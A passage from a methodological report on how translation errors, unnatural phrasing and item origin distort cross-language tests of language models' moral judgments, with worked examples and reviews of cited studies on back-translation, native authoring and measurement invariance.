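Correcting the questions and the scoring reduced the gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2, and the new scoring accounted for slightly more than half of that reduction. In Japanese, the new scoring changed nothing and the corrected questions closed the whole gap. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a study reports only the final scores.

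The correction method probably somewhat overstated how much of the gap was an artifact. Peter and colleagues selected questions that most strong models had failed in translation, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the question. They also changed 22 of the 250 English originals. This procedure favours wordings that strong models can handle, so it was bound to narrow the gap somewhat. A gap remained for the smaller GPT OSS 20B, which scored 81.2% in Swahili after both corrections, compared with 99.6% in English.

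### What carries over to value items

The error rate in translated exam questions probably applies to studies of values to some extent. In the regression data, 63% of the models' answers were to questions in which GPT-5.2 found at least one translation error. DeepL produced those translations, and Yukhymenko and colleagues cite evidence that recent language models translate better. Moral stories also contain fewer formulas and technical terms than exam questions, but they depend more on tone and on small words such as "should". A study of values therefore has to count the errors in its own translations.

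The flip rate can't be calculated from the drop in accuracy. Accuracy falls only by the number of answers that errors spoil minus the number they happen to correct, while the flip rate on value items includes every changed verdict. Suppose errors change six of a hundred verdicts from "acceptable" to "wrong" and five from "wrong" to "acceptable". The share of actions judged wrong rises by one percentage point, but eleven verdicts have flipped. Scattered errors therefore inflate the flip rate more than they shift average severity, while an error in an answer word that items share can shift both.

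Maths problems also don't reveal some translation errors that matter for values. Translating "determined" as "stubborn" doesn't change the answer to a problem about how many apples a boy has, but it may change whether a model takes his side in an argument.

Faulty items are also much harder to find without an answer key. Peter and colleagues had one, so they could search for questions that strong models got wrong. But when a translation error reverses a dilemma, a model gives a sensible verdict on the reversed version, and its answer doesn't reveal the error. Even with an answer key, their search missed some errors. One German problem had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday". Most models worked out the intended meaning and solved it, so Peter and colleagues noticed the error only when they read the text themselves.

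When Thellmann and colleagues predicted how each model would score on accuracy tests without translation errors, the scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same. If the same held for value items, ranking models by consistency would be safer than claiming that a particular model gives different answers in different languages on 20% of dilemmas. But it may not hold, because small errors will change the answers of a nearly undecided model more often than those of a model with firm judgments.

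### Does moral content survive translation?

There is also evidence that machine translation preserves most moral content. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish. Human readers had already labelled the posts using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

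If translation had destroyed the moral content, a classifier should recognize these concerns less reliably in Polish than in English. Skórski trained the same kind of simple classifier on each language and measured how often it ranked a post with a given label above a post without it, where chance would be 50%. For care in the Reddit posts, it did so 85.0% of the time in English and 84.3% in Polish. Across the five concerns and both platforms, the Polish score was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points lower. The gap was larger in some subsets, reaching 4.7 points for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter".

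This is good evidence that a Polish reader could still tell what a post was about. It is much weaker evidence that translation preserves verdicts, because each label covers both a virtue and its violation. "She looked after her father" and "She did not look after her father" both belong under care, so a translation that dropped the "not" could keep its label. The labels also came from the English posts, and no Polish speaker judged the translations independently.

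Skórski attributes the larger loss for authority to real differences in how Poles express authority, not to translation error. This is hard to accept, because the Polish texts were all translations of English posts with English readers' labels. Without posts by Polish writers, the data can't show how Poles write about authority, so some loss in translation seems at least as likely.

In a separate check that is more relevant here, Claude Sonnet reviewed about 200 translated posts from each of the ten subsets. It found serious errors, such as reversed meanings, grammatical failures and untranslated passages, in 1.5% of them, and minor problems, such as a softened tone, in a further 3.9%. If serious errors were equally common in dilemmas, a study of 200 items would contain about three. That wouldn't explain a flip rate of 20%, though it could easily explain one or two striking examples. Serious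 errors may be more common in dilemmas than this check suggests, because models from the same family did both the translating and the reviewing, and a long dilemma offers more opportunities for error than a tweet.

Polish also has far more text online than many of the languages in which value studies report the largest differences. Skórski's result makes serious translation errors less likely as a general explanation for differences between English and a well-supported language, but it provides little evidence about a Swahili translation or any particular item.

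### Back-translation

The traditional way to check a translation without reading it is to translate it back:

1. A translator puts the English item into the target language.
2. Another translator, who has not seen the English, puts the result back into English.
3. A reviewer compares the two English texts and marks each difference as harmless or serious.
4. A bilingual speaker examines the serious differences to find out which of the two translators made the mistake.
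5. The team corrects the translation and repeats the process until no serious difference remains.

A test item might read, "Hospital rules say that nurses must not tell relatives a diagnosis. A patient's cousin asks the nurse Maria about it, and Maria answers truthfully. Was that wrong?" The table shows a faulty German translation with its back-translation.

| English original | German translation | Back-translation |
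|---|---|---|
| nurses must not tell relatives a diagnosis | Pflegekräfte müssen Angehörigen keine Diagnose mitteilen | nurses do not have to tell relatives a diagnosis |
| A patient's cousin asks the nurse Maria | Die Cousine eines Patienten fragt die Krankenschwester Maria | A patient's cousin asks the nurse Maria |
| Maria answers truthfully | Maria antwortet ehrlich | Maria answers honestly |
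| Was that wrong? | War das falsch? | Was that wrong? |

The procedure catches the error in the first row. German "müssen" looks like English "must", but with a negative it means "do not have to", so the nurse in the German version breaks no rule. The difference between "truthfully" and "honestly" is harmless.

Back-translation misses two other changes. The German version makes the cousin a woman, but English "cousin" doesn't show gender. Back-translation would also miss that the French medical question turns the boy into a female patient, since "cette patiente" comes back as "this patient". The second change is in the last question, which can also mean "Was that a mistake?" in German because "falsch" is the usual word for an incorrect answer. It comes back as "wrong", so the ambiguity doesn't show.

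Even the error in the first row can go undetected if the back-translator corrects it. A rule that nurses don't have to tell relatives makes the question rather pointless, so the back-translator may assume a mistake and write "must not". Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey Translation and Back Translation*, a guide for field researchers, recommends a back-translator who knows neither the original nor the purpose of the questions, because someone familiar with the study may correct a faulty translation without noticing.

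The error can also go undetected because the second translation repeats it in reverse. A translation program that wrongly pairs "must not" with "müssen nicht" may do so in both directions, producing English identical to the original. It is safer to have a different program, or a person, translate the text back into English.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, by Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), defends back-translation against the charge that it hides errors. They found that current models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduce awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it out, and that a model's performance on translations into another language and back correlated at 0.94 with user ratings of the model. That correlation rests on six models and concerns their average quality. A method that ranks translators well can still miss a mistranslated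 "not" in a particular dilemma. Their finding about faithful translation suggests telling the back-translator to leave contradictions and odd phrases as they are.

Machine back-translation costs very little. Skórski paid about $200 to translate all the posts, or 0.4 cents each. At ten times that price per item, to allow for longer texts, translating 500 dilemmas back into English would cost about $20 per language. Comparing the two English versions takes longer, but it doesn't require a speaker of the target language, which is the method's main attraction.

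With human translators, the cost is harder to predict. Haavisto and Welsch (2024), in *Questionnaires for Everyone*, note that the classic procedure repeats the cycle until the two English versions match, so nobody knows in advance how many translators it will take. They examined two recent Finnish questionnaire adaptations that used back-translation, and neither repeated the cycle as the method prescribes.

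### Bilingual reviewers and translation teams

A reviewer who reads both languages can see the errors that back-translation hides, including the female cousin and the ambiguous "falsch". Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators mark every faulty passage in 25 items for each of nine languages, along with the matching English, if any. The translators labelled each error by type, rated it as major or minor, and wrote a corrected version with minimal changes. Researchers studying values could use the same procedure, with labels for errors in polarity, obligation, facts about people and answer options. They should also ask reviewers whether the correction would change their own verdict.

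Reviewing translations is slow, and one reviewer per language is not enough. Thellmann and colleagues had only one, so they couldn't measure how much two professionals would agree. Two reviewers who work separately also make it possible to estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 serious errors and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the 12 errors the first one found, or two thirds. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, there are about 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15 in total. Together the two found 14, so about one remains. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to miss the errors that are hard to spot.

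Language models can do only some of this work so far. In the comparison by Thellmann and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 44% of the passages that the professionals had marked, Mistral Large found 17%, and two other models found less than 10%. Some of the disagreement was over what counts as an error. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and newer ones may do better. But when a model finds no errors, that is weak evidence that a translation is accurate until someone has compared the model's findings with those of people on the same kind of item.

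A single overall score from a model is even less informative. Haavisto and Welsch had volunteers translate a short questionnaire into German with DeepL and GPT-4, then had GPT-4 score the translations for similarity to the English. All seven usable translations scored 100 out of 100, while the established German version averaged 98. The ten volunteers had rated their own German at a median of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the perfect scores reflect the limits of the scoring scale more than the quality of the translations. In a second study, a Portuguese speaker corrected an item whose meaning DeepL had changed, and GPT-4 suggested undoing the correction.

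Comparing translations seems to work better than scoring them one at a time. Yukhymenko and colleagues have a model write several translations of an item and then rank them, which exposed subtle errors that numerical scores missed. Because models favour whichever translation is listed first, they rotate the order over several rounds so that each translation appears in every position once. This multiplies the cost of machine translation by the number of drafts and rounds, but is still much cheaper than human review.

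Survey researchers often use a team instead of one translator and one checker. Innovations for Poverty Action describes a process in which professional translators write a first version, local field staff review it, and the translators revise it. An independent professional then translates it back, and the translators and field staff discuss the result. The professionals catch problems with grammar and terminology, while the field staff know what people call things. For a study of language models, the local reviewers could be native speakers who know what the study is trying to measure. This process takes several people's time in every language, but the team settles disputed wordings by discussion and records its reasons.

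Native speakers can help detect translation errors even without seeing the English. Beesetty asked them to judge the models' reasoning on translated maths problems, not the translations themselves. One reviewer of a Chinese answer remarked, unprompted, that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the question never mentioned spots. Researchers studying values can ask native speakers to retell each translated dilemma in their own words, then compare the retelling with the English. This would reveal a missing condition or a reversed request, though probably not a slightly stronger "should".

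Beesetty also tried an automatic check that compares the numbers in every language version of an item. It takes almost no effort to run, and it caught a problem whose Chinese version omitted the number of vacant apartments. It would also flag a change from six months to ten. But it missed the error in the spotted puppies item because the number 13 was still there, and it wrongly flagged Bengali numerals and Japanese fractions. The check is worth running on any item that contains ages, durations or sums of money.

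### Embedding similarity

Another automatic check compares the meaning of the two texts directly. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Skórski used LaBSE, an embedding model trained on many languages, to compare the English posts with their Polish translations. The translated pairs averaged 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. The check is fast and almost free, and it reliably finds translations that are missing, cut short or attached to the wrong item.

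Cosine similarity between text embeddings is poorly suited to finding a "not" lost in translation. As a simplified example, suppose that each word contributes a vector of length 1, that the vectors of different words are at right angles, and that a text's vector is their sum. Removing one word from a text of 20 different words then gives a cosine of √(19/20), or 0.975, with the original. With 100 words it is 0.995. Real embedding models also take word order and context into account, but a sentence and its negation share their subject and nearly all their words, and their vectors usually remain close.

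In Skórski's data, 5% of the translations scored below 0.789 and another 5% above 0.960. A drop of 0.025 would be too small to distinguish from this ordinary variation. A common rule is to accept any translation that scores above 0.80, and one that reverses the original meaning could easily pass.

Similarity scores also did not match the reviews of translation quality. Tweets about Hurricane Sandy had the lowest average similarity of the ten subsets, 0.843, yet they tied for the highest quality score from Claude Sonnet. Slang-heavy posts in another subset scored higher on similarity but lower on quality.

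A study that uses embedding similarity to detect translation errors can test the method by planting errors. The team takes 50 translations that reviewers have approved, removes a negation from each or changes "should" to "must", and checks whether the altered versions get clearly lower similarity scores than the originals. If they don't, the score is useful only for finding gross failures. Planted errors can also test a reviewer or a language model that checks translations.

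### Running the value test on a second translation

All these procedures check the text for errors, but reviewers may not know which errors affect a model's verdict. A more direct check is to rerun the value test on a second translation made independently of the first. Li and colleagues did this with Google Translate. If the model condemns Lena in one German version and approves of her in another, the difference can't come from the values it holds in German.

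The second translation also makes it possible to subtract the effect of errors that only one translator made. Let e be the probability of a "yes" in English, and a and b the probabilities with the two translations. With one translation, the squared gap (e − a)² includes the translator's errors. Multiplying the two gaps avoids this:

(e − a)(e − b)

Suppose a faithful translation would give probability v, and the translators' errors shift it by s and t, so that a = v + s and b = v + t. The product (e − a)(e − b) is then (e − v − s)(e − v − t). If the shifts are unrelated and average zero over many items, every term containing s or t averages to zero. This leaves (e − v)², the squared gap that a faithful translation would show.

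| English | First translation | Second translation | Squared gap, first translation | Product of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the second row, the first translator probably dropped a negation. That translation alone would suggest an enormous difference in values, but the product of the two gaps is zero. The product for a single item is too noisy to prove anything and can even be negative, so it should be averaged over all items. The English answers should also be split into two halves, one for each gap, because chance variation in a shared English estimate would push the product up.

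The last row may reflect a real difference or an error that both translations share. Both translators may have misread an ambiguous English phrase, or the language may have no close equivalent for a word like "fair". Two runs of the same translation program are especially likely to share errors, so the second version should come from a different program or, better, from a person. Both versions are also likely to contain wording that is correct but unnatural, which needs a separate control.

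A second translation roughly doubles the cost of translating and requires another set of model answers. If the team can't afford this, it can retranslate a sample of the items. Half of the sample should be chosen at random from items on which the model gave the same verdict across languages. If the team retranslated only items on which the verdict changed, some verdicts would change back by chance, making translation errors look more important than they are. The sample would also miss every item where a translation error hides a difference between languages.

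## Unnatural phrasing and items written by native speakers

Even a translation without errors can read like something no native speaker would write, and that alone may change a model's answer. One cause is idioms translated word for word. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) includes a dilemma in which Kevin, a police officer, must decide whether to arrest his cousin on thin evidence. If he waits, the real culprit may go on "claiming more victims". The Chinese version uses a verb for claiming that something is true, and the Russian version uses a verb for claiming something as one's due. Dictionaries give both for "claim", but a reader could miss that more people may get hurt. A model that misses this has less reason to favor an arrest, so it will seem to value family more in Chinese than in English.

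Formality can also change how a character comes across. If a woman writes on a forum that she "bailed on" her sister's birthday, a formal translation might say she "was unable to attend the celebration", which removes the flippancy that made her look careless. Translators into languages such as German must also choose between a formal and an informal "you", a distinction English doesn't make. A daughter who addresses her mother with the formal one sounds estranged from her.

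A model can infer where a story takes place from its names and institutions. The dilemma about Kevin keeps these details in Chinese and Russian, so the model may apply norms it associates with American police and give the same answer in every language. This would mask a difference that a story about local people might reveal. Calling him Wang Wei in Chinese removes the clue but changes the country along with the language. Li and colleagues adapted such details in their Chinese stories. Either choice is defensible, but researchers have to state whether they are asking about the same foreign case in two languages or about equivalent local cases.

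Finally, a translation keeps traces of English, such as its sentence structure and stock examples. In a well-known dilemma from psychology, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. A model trained mostly on English may recognize the story in a literal Hindi translation and repeat the verdict it learned from English discussions. Its answers would then agree across languages, even if it would give a different verdict on the same theft in a story written by a Hindi speaker.

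### An audit of English traces in Chinese tests

On tests with right answers, traces of English could raise a model's score without any better grasp of the language. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tried to measure this effect in Chinese. They call it the translation tax and define it by

score on the translation − score on a natural version = T + E

T is the gain from leftover traces of English, and E is the effect of errors in meaning, which usually lowers the score. No natural version exists, because it would need the same questions written in Chinese without going through English. Lin and colleagues therefore tried four indirect estimates, mainly on 228 questions from the Chinese translation of MMLU.

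For the back-translation estimate, DeepSeek's model translated the Chinese questions back into English, and three OpenAI models answered both English versions. The round trip was meant to destroy traces that had helped the models. Across these questions and a sample of reading-comprehension questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). GPT-5.4 mini had the largest fall, and it failed to return a readable answer to about 13% of the questions. Without that model, the fall was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Even a clear fall would be weak evidence of traces, because the round trip also damages the meaning and makes the English less natural.

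The cue-score estimate was meant to test whether items with more obvious traces of their English origin lose more from back-translation. A language model rated 30 items for how recognizable that origin was, and 26 were usable. For GPT-4o, the correlation between these ratings and the loss from back-translation was −0.34, the opposite direction from the hypothesis. But 25 of the 26 items showed no loss or gain, so the correlation is almost uninformative.

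The native control compared the translated questions with 545 questions from Chinese regional exams, originally written in Chinese. The table gives accuracy on both sets, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Model | Translated questions | Native questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 78.2% | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 64.5% | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.3% | 79.1% | +1.2 |
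| DeepSeek | 76.7% | 84.5% | −7.8 |
| Qwen-Max | 72.7% | 85.1% | −12.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2% | 57.2% | +4.0 |

Only the differences for DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, both Chinese models, are clearly distinguishable from zero. Traces of English in the translated questions might help the OpenAI models do relatively better on them. It seems at least as likely that the Chinese models have seen more Chinese exam material, but GLM-4.5, which is also Chinese, doesn't fit either explanation. The two sets of questions cover different subjects, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

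### Rewriting the same items naturally

The fourth estimate comes closest to what a study of values needs. DeepSeek's model rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese, with instructions to preserve the meaning, difficulty, technical terms, right answer and order of the options. The models then answered both versions. Because the language and content stay fixed, any systematic difference in the answers should come from the wording.

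Accuracy was 2.5 points higher on the rewritten questions, on average across five models, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. Lin and colleagues left out GLM-4.5 because it gave a readable answer to only 34% of the rewritten questions. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on items they call "high-residue" and fell by 1.5 points on "low-residue" items. The average rise fits the explanation that awkward Chinese had made some questions harder. If traces of English had been inflating the scores, removing them should have lowered accuracy.

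Even that explanation is doubtful, because the items were classified by how models performed on them and not rated for traces of English. An item counted as high-residue if all three OpenAI models solved it in English and at least one failed it in Chinese, and as low-residue if all three solved it in both languages. These three models therefore started with perfect scores on the low-residue items and could only get worse, while on the high-residue items they could improve.

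Scores on failed questions would recover somewhat after rewriting even if wording had no effect. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of question 70% of the time, however it is phrased. If researchers select the questions it has just failed, its score on them is zero, and on a second attempt it will solve about 70% of them. This is *regression to the mean*. To measure it, researchers can retest the models on the unchanged questions, or select questions using one set of models and test the rewritten versions on another.

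Rewriting can also change a question's content. GPT-4o checked all 119 rewritten questions and passed every one. Two people then reviewed 50 of them. One rejected a question that had lost the list of statements it asked about. The other rejected four and raised concerns that included a confusion between a half-sister and a stepsister, which would matter in a dilemma about marriage or inheritance, though it might not in a history question. On the 46 questions that both reviewers accepted, the average gain fell to 0.9 points.

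A formatting mistake had an even larger effect on the conclusions. In an early run, the rewritten options each had two labels ("A. A."), and rewriting appeared to affect OpenAI's models and the Chinese ones differently. That difference disappeared when Lin and colleagues removed the extra labels. They conclude overall that there is no single correction for translation, because the estimate depends on the method and the items.

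Someone who rewrites a translation to sound natural may also soften an accusation or make a character's motives sound more reasonable. It is safer to have a native speaker do the rewriting and to ask other native speakers how blameworthy the people in each version seem, without telling them which version is which. The team should also rewrite the English originals. If rewriting changes 10% of the verdicts in Hindi and 8% in English, translationese probably doesn't explain most of the change in Hindi.

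The team can then compare the difference between languages before and after rewriting. Suppose the share of actions a model calls acceptable is 15 percentage points higher in English than in translated Chinese, but only 6 points higher than in rewritten Chinese. Wording accounts for 9 of the 15 points, provided the rewriter did not change the moral content.

### Who writes, reviews and labels a native item

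A natively authored item is first written in the test language by a speaker of that language, so it has no English original to leave traces. It is easy to confuse who wrote a collection's items with who judged them. UniMoral, which contains the dilemma about Kevin, has items in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, with judgments from speakers of each language. However, its items are not natively authored, because a language model wrote or rephrased every dilemma in English.

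Kumar and Jurgens started from 16 dilemmas based on three psychological tests, including the Heinz dilemma. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote new dilemmas modelled on them, varying what drives the decision, such as emotions, laws or relationships. A related model condensed Reddit posts into dilemmas with two possible actions each, and the team picked 200 on a wide range of topics. A translation program then produced versions in the other five languages, and people checked them.

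The checks missed some errors in the printed Chinese version of Kevin's dilemma. The option to delay the arrest leaves out the words about delaying it and investigating further, and describes only the risks. In the story, the cousin is the son of Kevin's father's brother, but the answer options use a word for a different kind of cousin. A study that treats UniMoral's non-English dilemmas as native text would therefore fail to control for translation.

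Kumar and Jurgens recruited speakers of each language through the research platform Prolific to judge the dilemmas. They opened the studies at different times of day to reach people in regions where the language is common. Three people judged each of the 488 dilemmas in each language, giving 8,784 sets of answers. For 194 of the dilemmas, the judges also explained their choice and rated which principles and influences had mattered. Everyone filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values.

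These judgments can usefully be compared with those of a model that reads the same text. If a clumsy phrase makes Kevin's cousin look guilty, it may affect both Chinese readers and the model, so agreement with those readers is a fairer test than agreement with the English verdict. Comparisons between groups of people are less reliable because the groups read different translations. Spanish speakers put more weight on the good of the majority and Russian speakers on duty, but part of that difference may come from the text.

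Three judges are also too few to establish a group's view of a contested dilemma. If 60% of the speakers of each of two languages favour the same action, the majority of a three-person panel will favour it 65% of the time. Two such panels, one per language, will disagree on 46% of dilemmas even though the groups hold identical views. Using a larger panel and reporting the share of people who chose each action avoids much of this problem.

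Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, describe a complete procedure for native authoring, although their questions test factual knowledge. They collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages:

1. **Brief.** They took passages from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, and raters removed topics that are well known around the world.
2. **Writing.** Native speakers wrote difficult questions about the passages, each with one short answer. A pilot of 50 questions per language tested the instructions.
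3. **Review.** People hired through a different company checked the questions, corrected small faults and sent back those with larger ones.
4. **Answering.** Two more people answered each question. The team dropped it if either of them thought the original answer was wrong, or if their answers differed because the question was ambiguous.

Linguists also wrote the instructions for the models separately in each language. Otherwise, a question written by a native speaker could still follow a stilted, translated instruction.

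A team writing moral items could keep most of this procedure but use local advice columns or forums instead of Wikipedia. The instructions might ask writers for a conflict that could happen in their own town, and specify the item's length, the number of people involved and two possible actions. The answering step has to change, because dropping every item people disagree on would leave no real dilemmas. Readers should agree on the facts, such as who knew about a debt and who lost money, but they may disagree about who was wrong.

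### The cost of using different items

Having native speakers write the items avoids the unnatural phrasing of translation, but the items then differ between languages. If Hindi speakers write about relatives who share a house and English speakers write about flatmates, the answers can't be paired, so researchers can't calculate how often the model's answer flips between languages. They can only compare averages, and if the model condemns more people in Hindi, the reason may be that the Hindi stories describe worse behaviour.

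To measure how much the origin of questions matters, Hupkes and Bogoychev had people translate the English questions into the other 30 languages. A model's score in a language differed by up to 22 points depending on whether it answered local questions or translated English ones. Averaged over all the languages, the difference was less than 3.5 points for each of the 11 models, because gains in some languages cancelled losses in others. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the origin of the questions hardly matters.

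The models' ranking stayed the same, but the ranking of languages by difficulty changed (correlation 0.78). As with translation errors, comparisons between models may therefore be safer than conclusions about a single language, such as the claim that a model is strictest in Hindi.

The study also found that every model scored lower on Google Translate's versions of the questions than on human translations, with relative drops of 2% to 34%. The ranking of the models was again nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Current systems may do better, since the models date from around 2024 and Google Translate was given one sentence at a time. Human translation wouldn't remove the effect of a question's origin, because the comparison between local and English questions already used human translations.

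Differences in content can also look like an effect of translation. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, trained a program to detect which of 19 values, such as tradition or personal security, a sentence expresses. The program classified other people's text, so the results don't measure its own values. Only about 14% of the sentences were originally written in English, and the rest were machine-translated into English from eight languages. The program scored 0.254 on the original English and 0.320 on the translations, which would suggest that translation makes values easier to detect.

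The measure was the F1 score, averaged over the 19 values:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 score depends on how common the values are. Suppose a program finds half of the sentences that express a value and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. Its F1 score is 0.48 if 3.29% of sentences express the value, but 0.36 if only 1.56% do, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same. The 3.29% and 1.56% figures are the average rates in the translated and the original English sentences, respectively.

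Yeste and Rosso therefore drew samples of translated sentences that contained as many values per sentence as the English ones. The translations then lost their advantage, scoring 0.001, 0.011 and 0.032 lower than the original English in three training runs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Matching removes only the differences that somebody has measured, but the sentences also came from different newspapers and teams of annotators.

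Researchers who use dilemmas written by native speakers could match them across languages on topic, the relationship between the people, the harm done and how evenly local readers divide. They should do this before looking at the model's answers, since otherwise they could keep adjusting the match until a difference appears or disappears. Matched items are suited to testing whether a model's values differ by language. Unmatched items may be better for testing whether users get different verdicts, because if Hindi speakers ask more about their parents, the model's answers to those questions matter more to them.

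### Designs between translation and native writing

Writers in each language can work from a shared brief instead of a finished text. The brief lists facts: a widowed father can no longer live alone, his son moves him into a care home, the father agrees reluctantly, and the son visits every week. Each writer turns these facts into a story without seeing anyone else's version. This keeps the moral problem roughly fixed and leaves names, tone and sentence structure to the writer. Speakers of every language should contribute briefs so that the topics don't all come from English speakers.

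Different writers emphasize different facts, so each brief needs at least two writers per language. Comparing their versions lets the same-language baseline include variation between writers as well as sampling variation. Suppose a model gives different verdicts on 14% of pairs by two writers in the same language, and on 24% of pairs by writers in different languages. The excess is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. Its square root, 0.32, is the typical gap between the two languages in the probability of a given verdict.

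Writing items in both directions means writing half of them in English and half in, say, Hindi, then having translators produce the other version of each. Let d be how much more often a model answers "acceptable" in Hindi than in English when both texts are equally natural. Let t be how much more often it gives that answer because a text is a translation.

- For items that began in English, the Hindi text is the translation, so the difference between the languages is d + t.
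- For items that began in Hindi, the English text is the translation, so the difference is d − t.

If the model's approval rate is 12 percentage points higher in Hindi than in English on items first written in English, and 4 points higher on items first written in Hindi, then d is the average of the two differences, 8 points, and t is half the gap between them, 4 points. A study that used only the items first written in English would have reported a difference of 12 points.

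This calculation assumes that translating an item has the same effect in both languages. The effect of language may also depend on the topic. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that eight of eleven models answered local questions better in the local language than in English. If a model likewise changes its moral judgments most on topics that Hindi speakers choose, the average is still the model's mean language effect across both sets of items, but half the gap no longer measures only the effect of translation.

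Teams that already have parallel items can have native speakers rewrite them to sound natural, with the precautions described above. This takes less work than writing in both directions, but the topics are still the ones the original writers chose.

### Whether an item measures the same thing

An item has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in the same way in every language. Formally, with θ as the model's position on whatever the item measures,

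P(answer | θ, language) = P(answer | θ)

Once θ, the trait being measured, is known, the language should make no further difference to the answer. If it does, the item shows *differential item functioning*. An overall difference between groups is not enough to show this. If a model is worse at mathematics in Swahili, its scores will fall on all the problems, but if one problem becomes much harder than the others, that problem is probably faulty.

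Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such items in two translated tests, using the answers of about 100 models to each. In the simplest version of their method, the probability that a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where σ again turns a number into a probability. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so a fall in every model's ability looks exactly like a rise in every item's difficulty. Educational testers usually get around this by comparing groups of people with equal ability. With models this is harder, because a model's ability itself depends on the language.

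*Anchor items* offer a way out. These are items that the researcher assumes work equally well in both languages, so that any shift in their measured difficulty must come from the models. Subtracting the average shift of the anchors from the shift of every other item shows which items have changed. Here is a small invented example:

| Item | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Swahili | Shift | Shift after subtracting the anchors' average |
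|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Anchor 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Anchor 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | – |
| Item A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Item B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Item A is harder in Swahili, but only by as much as the anchors, so nothing is wrong with it. Item B has an extra shift of 1.2. A model with an ability of 0.2 would solve it 50% of the time in English. The general drop in Swahili would lower this to 35%, and the extra shift lowers it further to 14%. In a real analysis, researchers would also have to check that the extra shift is larger than chance would produce.

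Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors. On the maths test MGSM, an average of 48% of the remaining items had shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English. On a translated version of MMLU, the average was 32%, with 69% in Swahili. The average shift over all the tested items was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may cope better with the same items.

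The method shows which items have shifted but not why they shifted. Peter and colleagues corrected translation errors in MGSM, so some of the shifts probably come from those errors and others from awkward wording. In MMLU, science questions were more stable than those on subjects such as the humanities and business. Moral items are probably closer to the less stable group.

### Why value items are harder to test

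The same formula can describe moral judgments if θ stands for how permissive a model is and b for how hard an action is to accept. P is then the probability that the model answers "acceptable". The calculation is the same, but moral items have no answer key to help interpret the results.

As a result, the anchor method can flag a real value difference as a faulty item. Suppose a model is equally permissive in English and Hindi, except that in Hindi it strongly disapproves of leaving elderly parents in care homes. The method would flag only the items about care homes, and a team that removed them as badly translated would delete its main finding.

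The opposite mistake is also possible. If the Hindi answer word for "wrong" is too harsh, the model looks more lenient on every item, including the anchors. The method then flags nothing, and the whole shift looks like the result of a more permissive model.

The choice of anchors therefore matters more for value items, and it shouldn't rest on the model's own answers. One option is to have bilingual people answer both versions some weeks apart and use the items on which their judgments stay the same as anchors. This assumes that bilingual people's moral views don't change with the language. Items about acts that everyone condemns make poor anchors, because even a large shift hardly changes an answer that is nearly certain.

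The method also needs many respondents, and a study of one model has only one in each language. Running the model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its answers, but it doesn't show how models with other values would respond to the same items. When a value item is flagged, the best next step is to have several native speakers each write a new version from a brief. If the shift appears in all their versions, unnatural wording is a much less likely explanation.

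Published comparisons often report differences between languages without any such test. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models 777 questions from 21 psychological questionnaires in eight languages. They translated the questions with a program, and two researchers checked a sample of the translations. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from those in English by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum, which is a quarter of a point to one point on a five-point scale.

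The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about God's love as a source of self-worth. The models also scored 6.7% higher in Arabic on interest in religious activities, on a separate questionnaire, so a single badly translated question is an unlikely explanation. But the usual Arabic word for God may lead a model to treat the respondent as Muslim. The subscale would then measure how the model represents Arabic speakers at least as much as any attitude of its own. Xie and colleagues argue that such differences need no correction because the models learned from texts in many languages. That would be reasonable if the questionnaires measured the same thing in each language, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

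## Weaker comprehension and uneven tokenization

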